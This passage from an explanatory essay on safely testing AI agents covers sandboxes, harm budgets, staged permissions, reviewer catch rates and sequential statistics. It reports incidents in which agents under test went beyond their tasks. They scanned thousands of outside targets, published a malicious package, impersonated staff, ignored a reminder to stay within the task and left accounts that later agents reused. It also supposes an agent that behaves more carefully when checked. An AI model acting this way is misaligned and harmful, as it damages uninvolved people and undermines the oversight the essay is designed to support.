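Earlier runs also affected later ones. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. A test that reaches the outside world can therefore affect later tests as well as harm people.

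### Resuming with less internet access

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume that week. AISI had made the three changes it promised in August:

- **Network access.** Testers now have to justify internet access each time, where before it was the default. Finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
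- **Monitoring.** New monitoring follows each run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable agent may go beyond its task, and they check that the intended route to a solution works. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

Removing the open connection makes a test somewhat less realistic. The connection gave agents the same tools as a real attacker, so an agent without it may not show everything it can do. Irregular, the firm that built the tests in Anthropic's incidents, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realism, though it admits that such access may let models get past containment. A restricted network may also make a test easier to recognise, which limits how much a clean result can prove.

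Simulations can recover part of what testers lose. On 28 September, shortly before the tests resumed, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The simulations put no outsiders at risk, and comparing models is useful even if the exact rates are not realistic.

In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November, similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown. The warning seems right, because when Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's incident, the model quickly stopped following a reminder to stay within its task.

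### Subtracting the expected harm

The office company's earlier calculations assumed that its tests did no harm. If a test can do harm, the company should use a fuller rule:

net value = value of information − running cost − expected harm

Suppose the company tests the repaired agent on real deletion requests from customers. A failure in a live run costs 300, less than the 2,000 the company would lose by restoring permission to an unrepaired agent, because testers are watching and stop at the first failure. As before, there is a 10% chance that the repair failed, an unrepaired agent fails in 10% of runs, and each run costs 1.

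A plan of 29 live runs has a value of information of about 81 and a running cost of 29. An unrepaired agent has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 29 runs, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.95 × 300, or about 29. Subtracting the running cost and the expected harm leaves a net value of about 23, compared with 52 when the same runs were harmless.

Now suppose the company first runs 50 tests in a sandbox at 0.02 each, for a total of 1. Assume again that there is a 40% chance that the sandbox hides the fault. About 60% of unrepaired agents would then fail in the sandbox, where they do no harm, and the company would cancel the live runs. The sums change as follows:

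| | 29 live runs | 50 sandbox tests, then 29 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 81 | 86 |
| Cost of live runs | 29 | 27 |
| Cost of sandbox tests | 0 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 29 | 12 |
| Net value | 23 | 46 |

The sandbox tests cost 1 and double the net value. Most of the gain comes from the lower expected harm. The order matters because live runs that came first would do their damage before the sandbox tests began.

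After clean sandbox tests, the company also needs fewer live runs. The best number is 19, which raises the net value to about 50. The company should still do live runs, because the sandbox misses so many unrepaired agents that restoring permission on its evidence alone would have a net value of only about 8.

The advantage of starting in the sandbox grows with the cost of a live failure:

| Cost of one live failure | Best number of live runs without a sandbox | Net value | Best number of live runs after the sandbox | Net value |
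|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 52 | 21 | 60 |
| 100 | 28 | 42 | 20 | 57 |
| 300 | 27 | 23 | 19 | 50 |
| 500 | 26 | 4 | 18 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 |

Without a sandbox, live testing stops being worthwhile when a failure costs more than about 550 units. If the company kept deleted records for 30 days so that it could restore them, and this cut the cost of a live failure from 300 to 100, the table shows that the best plan would gain 19 units without a sandbox and 7 with one. During testing, the agent should not be able to see that records can be restored unless this will also be true at work, since it may be more careless with records it thinks someone can restore.

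These figures are for a perfectly sealed sandbox, which Anthropic's misconfigured tests did not have. For the office company, a small risk of a leak hardly matters. With a 1% chance that the sandbox was accidentally connected to the real database, the expected harm would be about 0.2 units. If a leaked failure did 100 times as much harm, as it might in a test of hacking skills, the expected harm would be about 18 units, and the sandbox tests would need careful controls of their own.

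### Setting a harm budget

A company may also want to limit the harm its tests can do, however much it would learn from them. It can do this with a harm budget, which is the maximum expected harm that a testing programme may cause. The budget should cover the whole programme, because a separate limit for each test would let the total grow with the number of tests.

Suppose the office company limits the expected harm from testing to 15 units. Without a sandbox, it could do at most six live runs, with an expected harm of about 14. But fewer than eight runs cannot change its decision, so any live tests within the limit would endanger customers' records without affecting what the company decides. The company should either find a safer way to test or not test at all.

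Testers can solve this problem by using the sandbox first. Even an unlimited number of live runs would then have an expected harm of only about 12, because sandbox tests have already caught most unrepaired agents and testers stop live runs at the first failure.

The expected harm depends on the prior, so people who trust the repair will think the tests are safer. The developer, who is 97% confident in the repair, would calculate an expected harm of about 9 for 29 live runs without a sandbox. The security officer, who is 80% confident, would calculate 57. The company should use the officer's figure for the budget, because the people at risk should not have to depend on the developer's optimism. By the officer's estimate, even the plan of 50 sandbox tests and 19 live runs would exceed the budget, with an expected harm of 21. A sandbox with only a 20% chance of hiding the fault would reduce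 that harm to about 11.

AISI's experience suggests that a budget should also expire. Its judgement about internet access may have been reasonable for the models it originally considered, but a more capable model is more likely to find a way to cause harm and may cause more of it. Testers should therefore recalculate the expected harm for each new model before running any tests.

### Three ways to explore safely

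Researchers who train agents by trial and error have studied a similar problem, called safe exploration, in which an agent must learn which actions are safe without doing too much damage. Their methods can help testers choose which live tests to run, but each depends on assumptions that an AI agent can break.

One approach is to start with actions known to be safe and extend outwards. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, works roughly like this:

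1. Start with at least one action that is known to be safe.
2. Try actions in the safe set and measure how safe each one is.
3. Use the results to calculate a cautious estimate for similar actions that nobody has tried.
4. Add an action to the safe set if even its cautious estimate meets the safety threshold, then repeat from step 2.

The method assumes that similar actions are similarly safe. Suppose 1,500 tests without a failure have shown that the office agent fails in at most 0.2% of 20-step sessions. If the company assumes that each additional step raises the failure rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, it can extend its tests to 100-step sessions and expect a failure rate of at most 1%.

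This assumption fails when an agent's behaviour changes suddenly, as it did when Yue's email agent went through compaction. Two sessions that differ by a single step could fall on opposite sides of such a change. The company should therefore treat sessions with compaction as a new region and start again there with the safest tests it can devise.

A different approach starts with all actions allowed and removes the unsafe ones. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that repeatedly tries actions and sees after each one whether it caused damage. In the simplest version, the learner drops any action as soon as it causes damage. It never drops a perfectly safe action, and it eventually finds every unsafe one if it keeps trying all the actions that remain.

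Castellano and colleagues measure exposure by how many times the learner uses an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. (Exposure here does not mean the share of an agent's work that falls in a region.) An action that causes damage with probability μ takes 1/μ uses on average to cause the damage that shows it is unsafe. The expected exposure is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe actions, however long the learner continues.

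Suppose the office agent handles 20 kinds of deletion, and two of them each fail 10% of the time. The company would use those two a combined 20 times on average before it had caught both. If it chose at random among the kinds still in use, this would take about 290 deletions in total. It would also cause exactly two failures, and at 300 each, their harm would far outweigh the value of any test of the repair. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that a learner without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid some unsafe events. Their method is therefore better suited to a sandbox, or to failures that do little harm.

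If the company can tolerate a low failure rate, one failure is not enough reason to drop an action. For this case, Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, which repeatedly compares how well the results so far fit an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. The test may wrongly drop some safe actions, and reducing that risk means using unsafe actions more often before dropping them.

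This approach assumes that each action's failure rate stays the same and that damage is visible right away. The first assumption fails when the agent is updated, and the second fails if a customer discovers a missing record months later. Castellano and colleagues extend the method to harm that appears after a delay, but longer delays mean more exposure to harm.

Testers can also learn from behaviour that never happens. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) builds a model that predicts the results of actions. The model generates imaginary sequences of actions, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A second model learns from these labels to predict how the person would label other steps. The method looks for four kinds of example: those where its predictions are most uncertain, those it predicts the person will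 like, those it predicts the person will find unsafe, and those unlike anything the person has labelled.

In a simple navigation task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. However, a program supplied the labels instead of a person, so the experiment did not test whether people can label such examples reliably.

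The method needs an accurate model of the surroundings, data to build that model, and someone who can recognise harm from a description. Reddy and colleagues collected their data by taking random actions. That would be reckless in a real customer database, but they note that safe demonstrations by an expert could be used instead.

For an office agent built around a language model, labels of this kind show what people consider unsafe but not what the agent will do. Mythos 5 often continued an attack that it had said would harm a real person. The company could still use hypothetical cases before testing to settle what counts as a failure, since reviewers might disagree about, for instance, whether merging two duplicate records requires approval.

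### Why a learner cannot safely try everything

Careful exploration cannot remove every danger to a learner. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider a learner that is guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They prove that for any event, such as the learner's destruction, with probability 1 either the event will occur or the learner will permanently lose the ability to cause it. They call a learner that can no longer cause its own destruction "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to reach that point.

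The proof has two steps. First, the learner must keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that one more attempt at something would bring the highest possible reward forever. Second, if each attempt has at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it for *k* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers nearly the highest reward forever, because a learner that found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues argue that this bleak result explains why so much research assumes that a learner can get from any situation to any other. Under that assumption every mistake is recoverable, so methods that depend on it may fail badly where some mistakes, such as deleting a record that has no backup, are permanent.

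An office company runs a limited number of tests and can refuse some, so the theorem does not predict that its testing will end in disaster. But the theorem does count against the idea that testers should eventually try everything. For example, one of the paper's authors was right, as a child, not to test whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough.

A learner that weighs the value of information against the loss from gathering it can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first and has a 50% chance of starting to give 1 at some unknown time. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it still gives 0 at step 100, there is a 99% chance that it will never give 1, and trying it again would reduce the expected reward to below 0.46. The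 learner may never find out whether the action would have started to give 1, and Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable.

They propose a learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot by watching. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to hand over control. The mentor doesn't have to be especially good at the task but must be trusted not to cause the harm in question. Similarly, the office company could have an employee handle any untested kind of deletion, then use the records to build sandbox tests.

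### Lessons from dose escalation

Doctors who give a new drug to people for the first time also have to risk harm in order to learn about it. They usually start with a low dose and raise it in steps. A traditional rule for cancer drugs, known as the 3+3 design, tells them when to stop:

1. Give the dose to three patients.
2. If none has a severe side effect, move to the next dose.
3. If one does, give the same dose to three more patients, and move up only if none of them has a severe side effect.
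4. If two or more patients at the same dose have severe side effects, stop. The next lower dose is usually taken as the highest tolerable one.

The rule limits how many people a bad dose can hurt, but it is a crude way to measure risk. If a dose causes severe side effects in 50% of patients, the doctors will still move past it 17% of the time. That chance rises to 49% when the side-effect rate is 30%, and to 91% when the rate is 10%.

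Seriously ill patients may accept such risks for a chance of benefit. The rule would be far too lenient for the office company, since an unrepaired agent that fails in 10% of runs would also move up 91% of the time. The company can still start small and set a stopping rule in advance when it restores permissions in stages, but it needs many more runs at each step.

Dose escalation also assumes that harm generally increases with the dose and appears before the next patient receives the drug. That assumption failed in a 2006 trial in London. Six healthy volunteers received the drug TGN1412 at about 1/500 of a dose that had been safe in animals, and all six became critically ill. They received it only minutes apart, so the others had already been dosed when the first man reacted. European regulators later advised leaving time between the first few volunteers in such trials.

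The same precaution matters a lot for the office agent. If the company ran all 29 live tests at once, an unrepaired agent would cause 2.9 failures on average before anyone could stop it. The expected harm would rise from 29 to 87, and the net value would fall from 23 to −35. With sandbox tests first, running the live tests all at once would cut the net value from 46 to 23. Testers should therefore wait after each live run for as long as a failure might take to show up.

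### Harm that nobody can undo

The net-value rule treats a 4% chance of losing 300 as equal to a certain loss of 12. This is reasonable for a company that runs many tests and can repair or pay for the damage, but harder to defend when the damage is permanent.

The worst outcome can also be far worse than the average suggests. The average of 300 might mean that every live failure costs 300, or that 99% of failures cost 100 and 1% cost 20,100 because they destroy something the company cannot replace. The net value is the same in both cases, but in the second, one in a hundred failures would cost ten times as much as restoring permission to an unrepaired agent. A company that could not survive such a loss should give it more weight than the average does.

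One remedy is to set a separate limit on the probability of irreversible harm. Suppose the office company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that its tests permanently destroy a record. With 50 sandbox tests and 19 live runs, there is about a 3.5% chance of a live failure. The company can therefore meet its limit only if fewer than 3% of its attempts to restore a deleted record fail. By the rule of three, about 105 practice restorations without a failure would support that claim, and they could all use invented records.

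A limit that keeps each company's risk small may still be too loose for the industry as a whole. If 100 companies each ran a plan with a 3.8% chance of a live failure, and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 98% chance of at least one failure.

When a live test could cause permanent harm, waiting has value because the company can still run the test later, once it has a better sandbox or a more reliable backup.

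Refusing to test can also cause permanent harm if people use the agent anyway. AISI says it exists to uncover behaviour like that of the July agents before more capable models are widely deployed. This is a good reason to test, but a weaker reason to test on the open internet. Testers should compare a risky test with the best safer test available, not only with no test.

### People who never agreed to the test

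Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, most of the people affected by the incidents of 2026 did not know that they were taking part in a test. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Anthropic's unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the one in its exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

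Organisations that study AI have been affected too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents taking part in another organisation's safety tests probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. The agents did not access any private data, but the events came two months after AISI publicly warned other testers about the danger.

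The net-value rule is a poor guide here because it lets one person's gain offset another's loss. In the example, a plan of 29 live runs is worth 81 to the company and does 29 units of expected harm, much of it to customers. The plan passes the rule even if those customers get nothing from it. Medical researchers do not normally accept this reasoning. They have to ask volunteers for consent even when a trial would greatly benefit other people.

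Consent can't be required for every remote risk, though. Learner drivers practise on public roads without asking the other drivers, and nearly everyone accepts this because the risk is low, the public benefits, and there are rules and insurance. A tester who had to guarantee that no outsider could be affected could never run a test. It seems more reasonable to set the same strict limit on the probability of harming outsiders, however much the tester stands to gain, and to use the net-value rule only to choose among the plans that meet it.

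Telling people afterwards is necessary, but it is not consent. AISI worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

Unlike a tester on the open internet, the office company knows whose records are at risk, so it could limit its live tests to customers who agree to take part after it explains what might go wrong and how it would restore their data. These customers may not be typical. If customers with large or complicated accounts tend to refuse, clean results will be weaker evidence about such accounts, and the company should test them more thoroughly in the sandbox.

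Asking customers for consent also costs money. If it doubled the cost of each live run from 1 to 2, the best plan after the sandbox tests would have 13 live runs instead of 19, and its net value would fall from 50 to 35. That is still more than the 23 the company could gain by skipping the sandbox and testing on customers without their consent.

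## Restoring permissions in stages and deciding when to stop

If the repaired agent passes its 50 sandbox tests and 19 live runs, the company can be about 99.4% confident, on the earlier assumptions, that the repair worked. But this figure covers only a single fault that appears in 10% of long sessions, and the agent could still delete the wrong records for another reason. The company can limit the damage from untested faults by restoring permissions in stages, using error-free work at each stage as evidence for moving to a larger one.

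### How fast a fleet may grow

Developers of autonomous vehicles already work this way, putting a few cars on the road before they put many. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly such a fleet may grow. They use conservative Bayesian inference to put a limit on the chance of any mishap over a finite future period, which takes far less evidence than showing a very low accident rate. The method has five steps:

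1. State the prior confidence *P* that the system is, for practical purposes, free of mishaps. Assume nothing about how bad it is otherwise.
2. Count the operation completed so far without a mishap.
3. Choose how confident to be that the next period will also be free of mishaps.
4. Find the longest future period for which the least favourable prior compatible with *P* still gives that confidence. This is the confidence horizon.
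5. Enlarge the fleet only as far as the planned operation fits within the horizon, and recalculate after each clean period.

If the next period is *k* times as long as the clean operation so far, the probability of completing it without a mishap is at least the smallest value of:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*], for *x* between 0 and 1

Here *x* is the probability that a flawed system would have got this far without a mishap. If *x* is small, a flawed system would probably have failed already. If *x* is close to 1, it fails so rarely that it will probably survive the next period too. The worst case is a value of *x* between these extremes.

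Bishop and colleagues give the prior confidence needed for steps of different sizes:

| Next period, as a multiple of clean operation so far | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A very large step requires a prior almost as high as the desired confidence, because a short record is weak evidence of how the agent will behave over a much longer period.

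In one of their examples, the decision-maker has 80% prior confidence and wants 90% confidence in each step, so each step can be three times as long as the clean record:

| Month | Test vehicles | Clean vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine vehicles, the 39 vehicle-months last for 4.3 months.

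The 80% is confidence that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. That confidence has to come from simulations, laboratory tests and private test tracks. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, a fleet that safe would have at most a 1% chance of an accident in its first 100 vehicle-months, so Bishop and colleagues treat the rate as zero for that long. In the remaining 20%, the accident rate could be anything. The first month has no clean record behind it, so in the worst case its chance of an accident is 20%. That is also roughly the worst case for the whole early programme, because the 80% chance that the cars are sound doesn't shrink as the fleet grows. If the cars are unsafe, starting with a small fleet means the problem will probably show up while few are on the road.

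Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show that an assessor with 80% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 failure-free uses before they can put the chance of an accident on the next use below 1 in 10,000. Claiming an even lower rate with the same 80% confidence would not reduce the early risk, because that risk comes from the remaining 20% doubt.

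The method also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. A single accident destroys the confidence built so far, which seems right for early operation, when a good car should have no accidents.

### Three stages for the office agent

Until now, a failure has meant deleting a record without approval. Once the company stops approving every deletion, it needs another definition, so we can call a deletion wrong if a careful, fully informed employee would refuse to make it. The agent's history of waiting for approval is poor evidence that it will avoid wrong deletions.

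Suppose the company is 80% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the agent's deletions would be wrong, and wants 90% confidence in each stage. Like the car maker, it can allow three times as many deletions as it has checked. Its reviewers catch about 90% of wrong deletions, so each deletion they check counts as 0.9 of a test.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the agent back |
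|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every deletion | Propose deletions, which software blocks until a person approves them | 112 proposals, none wrong (worth 100 tests) | A wrong proposal restarts the count; getting round the block means suspension |
| Approval of a sample | Make up to 300 deletions, with a random one in five held for approval | People check all 300 while the records are still restorable, and find none wrong | A wrong deletion, an attempt to get round a refusal, an update or a gap in the logs |
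| Autonomy with limits | Make up to 1,110 deletions, at most 30 a day, all restorable for 30 days | People check a random one in ten and find none wrong; the company then sets a new limit | Any of the events above, or an attempt to exceed the daily limit |

The limit of 1,110 deletions is three times the 370 tests' worth of evidence from the first two stages. Even at the acceptable rate of 1 in 100,000, that many deletions have about a 1% chance of including a wrong one, so the 90% figure is slightly optimistic. Evidence also accumulates more slowly when the agent acts autonomously. Checking one in ten of the 1,110 deletions adds only about 100 tests, which raises the next limit to 1,410.

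Returning an agent to full approval should be easier than giving it more permissions, because an unnecessary return takes some reviewing time, whereas a late one could lose customers' records. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that, for each skill separately, promotion require evidence and a person's recorded authorisation, while demotion is automatic. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, similarly demotes an agent when its results cross a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. Some permissions don't need this treatment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work, which would include the office agent's lookups.

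An agent may also have to return to an earlier stage even if it hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. A trading agent's good results in calm markets remain valid during a crash, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone. The office agent's results would stop applying if the company bought a competitor and merged the two customer databases.

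Demotion must also cancel work already in the queue. In Shajari's design, every permission carries a version number that increases whenever the agent's authority changes. If the agent gets a trade approved under version 41 and the agent's limit shrinks before the trade goes through, the system rejects the trade because the current version is 42. Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading.

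### Why approved deletions prove less

A record of approved deletions depends on the reviewers as well as the agent, and the reviewers may approve requests without checking them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more worrying test, which the software blog Hyrax attributes to Anthropic, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

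At a catch rate of 13.6%, the company would need about 735 proposals without a refusal, instead of 112, to equal 100 tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that relaxes its permissions after repeated approvals could therefore be responding to people's fatigue.

The company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends mixing wrong proposals into the reviewers' queue and blocking them before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers catch all 30 varied planted errors, the rule of three puts their miss rate at no more than about 10%, which is where the 0.9 comes from. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)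 suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. The company should also stop counting approvals towards the agent's promotion until its reviewers pass again.

If the agent is more careful when it expects someone to check, even perfect reviewers won't see how it behaves the rest of the time. In the second stage, the agent therefore submits every deletion in the same way, and software randomly picks which ones to hold for review. The agent can't know in advance which proposals a person will see, so the sample is fair evidence about the rest. Sampling also gives reviewers fewer proposals to read, which helps them pay attention to each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day and reads each one with a reviewer who receives 500 and approves a malicious request buried among them.

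### Checking until the results look good

At every stage, somebody will want to look at the results early and stop as soon as they are good enough. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of deletions go wrong. Any of these plans would be valid if the company chose it beforehand:

| Tests | Failures allowed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0 |
| 473 | 1 |
| 628 | 2 |
| 773 | 3 |
| 913 | 4 |
| 1,049 | 5 |

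An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing any one plan. If testers start with the first plan and move on to the next whenever the agent falls short, its chance of passing rises to 9% by the third plan and 13% by the sixth. If they could check after every test and continue forever, the agent would be certain to pass eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* for ordinary significance tests.

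Abraham Wald's sequential test, from 1945, allows a check after every result. Testers first choose a failure rate that would be unacceptable, here 1%, and one that a good agent might have, here 0.1%. They start with an evidence score *E* of 1. After each test, they multiply it by the probability of the result for the good agent divided by its probability for the unacceptable one:

- after a clean test, multiply *E* by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009
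- after a failure, multiply *E* by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1

They accept the agent once *E* reaches 1/α, where α is the highest chance they will tolerate of accepting an unacceptable agent. For α = 5%, the boundary is 20.

The score works like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar. If the true failure rate is 1%, every bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the failure rate is higher, the gambler's odds are worse. The guarantee therefore holds however often testers check the score and whenever they stop. Statisticians call such a score an e-value, or an e-process when it is updated over time.

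The office agent would need 332 clean tests in a row to reach 20, slightly more than the 300 in the fixed plan. In return, an agent that fails once can still pass, with a total of 587 tests. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would eventually pass, after about 445 tests on average, whereas it would fail the fixed plan about a quarter of the time.

Testers can also set a lower limit on *E* at which they give up. If they stop when *E* falls to 0.1, they have at most a 10% chance of rejecting an agent with a 0.1% failure rate. Two failures in the first 250 tests would be enough to stop. If they can't agree on a good agent's failure rate, they can run the test with several rates and average the scores. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is also a valid e-value. Testers must choose the rates before seeing any results.

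The test removes only the error caused by checking the results repeatedly. The result is still unreliable if the tasks don't represent real work or if a fault makes failures cluster.

### An error allowance for updates

Each update to the agent requires a new decision, and small risks of error add up. If the company tested 20 unacceptable versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, it would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

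Agents that rewrite their own instructions face this problem constantly. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that kept any change that raised their score on the same 40 maths problems. When no real improvement was available, they still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of those were no better than what they replaced. The PACE method instead compares the old and new versions on the same problems and bets half of a running score on the new version whenever their results differ. It accepts the change when the running score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. This almost eliminated false acceptances, but the guaranteed 5% limit on their probability applies to each decision, not to the whole run.

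Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk for the whole run by giving successive tests shrinking shares of one error allowance, δ. One schedule allows test number *k* an error probability of:

α = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

The shares never add up to more than δ, however many updates there are. If the office company sets δ at 5%, the first update gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. For these three updates, the boundary for *E* rises from 40 to 120 to 2,200, and the number of clean tests needed rises from 408 to 530 to 851. Versions that fail also use up their shares. The company can't reset the allowance when the shares become too small, because that would break the guarantee.

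Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical calculation. When the program adopted any change that looked better in a quick screening, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was no improvement. With the shared allowance, no runs did, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at a constant 5% also produced no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the shared allowance, so this experiment supports proper testing more than it supports the shrinking shares.

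*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) presents TRUST, a method that gives a weaker guarantee so that more good updates get through. It caps the expected share of accepted updates that worsen performance by more than a given tolerance at a chosen allowance. Before any results arrive, the system sets α for each test from what remains of the allowance, and it accepts the update if its evidence score reaches 1/α. With an allowance of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, α starts at 1%, so the first update needs a score of 100. If the system accepts it, the next update needs only 50, because one mistake would now be a smaller share of the accepted updates. A language model can direct more of the allowance to promising updates, and the guarantee holds even if it chooses badly.

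Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on three reading and programming benchmarks. On average, 2.78% of the updates TRUST accepted failed to improve the agent, compared with 45.59% when the agent kept every update that scored higher. Final scores rose by 24.8 percentage points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simpler rule. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' method made no false acceptances, but together they accepted only three updates across all the runs.

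These are good results for improving performance, but the guarantee is too weak to support a safety claim. In the main experiments, it allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to be bad, and counted an update as bad only if it lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points. Smaller losses can also accumulate over successive updates, a problem that researchers on medical software call bio-creep. The proof also assumes a limit on how much reusing old test questions inflates the scores of new versions, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine that limit from data.

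For unauthorised or wrong deletions, the company should use an allowance like Wu and colleagues' and test each version against the same fixed limit to prevent gradual drift. The company will reject some good updates as a result. If the developer withdraws the old version, the company may have to run the new one with fewer permissions until it passes the test.

### Stopping without restoring permission

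Sometimes no affordable set of tests could justify restoring permission, and the company should recognise this before paying for them. One sign is that the required evidence takes longer to collect than each version of the model stays in use. At 100 deletions a week, the office agent needs just over four weeks to complete the first two stages. If the developer replaces the model every four weeks, and the company has no good argument for applying one version's results to the next, the agent will never reach the third stage.

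Another sign is a weak prior. With 80% prior confidence, the company could go from 100 clean deletions to 10,000 in four stages if people checked every deletion. With 26%, each stage could add only a fifth to the record, so the same growth would take 26 stages. The risk in the first stage would also be much higher. Salako and Zhao find that when tests may be correlated, testing is futile below a certain level of prior confidence, because even favourable results eventually reduce confidence. A company in this position needs a better repair or a different kind of evidence.

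Repeated failures are also a reason to stop. In the sequential test above, each failure cancels the evidence from about 254 clean tests. The company could decide in advance to stop testing a repair if the agent falls back twice because of the same fault. It should also set a maximum number of tests and a final date, because after months of work someone can always argue for one more batch.

Stopping means that nobody can show at a reasonable cost that the agent is safe enough, not that the agent is unsafe. The company's records should make clear which of these applies, so that a later team doesn't mistake an unfinished test for a failed or passed one.

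Requiring approval for every deletion indefinitely protects customers only while reviewers keep catching the planted errors. It may be simpler to remove the agent's deletion access and have an employee make the deletions. Deletions are a small share of the agent's tasks, so it could keep almost all of its work. The company can reconsider if the developer builds a gate that covers every route to a deletion, or if a change to the database makes every deletion reversible.

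## Who chooses the tests and how to check the choice

The company might ask the developer to choose the tests, since the developer knows the office agent's software best. But the developer also wants the agent back at work, and it can slant the plan toward tests the agent will pass without saying anything false. For example, if the fault appears only in long sessions, 29 short sessions won't reveal it.

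Selective reporting is harder to spot. Suppose the repair failed, the agent deletes without approval in 10% of long sessions, and the developer runs up to five batches of 20. Whenever a batch contains a failure, someone blames a fault in the test, such as a slow server, and the developer reports only a clean batch. Each batch has a 12% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean batch in five is 48%. A company that starts out 90% confident in the repair and treats the 20 clean runs as if they were the only batch will become 98.7% confident. If it knew how the developer picked the batch, it would be only 95.0% confident, below the 95.2% it needs to restore permission.

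An investigator can err in the other direction by testing until something fails. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the company's limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests and a 95% chance in 30,000. The failure is real and the developer should repair it, but it shows little about whether the agent meets the limit unless the investigator also reports how many tests were run. Widening the definition of failure after reading the transcripts has much the same effect.

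### What fixing the plan in advance prevents

The usual remedy is to write the plan before testing starts and give a dated copy to someone with no stake in the result. The plan should specify the regions, the number of tests in each, the definition of a failure, the permitted reasons for discarding a run, and what the company will do after each possible result. The developer then can't discard a batch because of its results or stop testing when the results look good, and the investigator can't redraw a region's boundaries to fit the failures.

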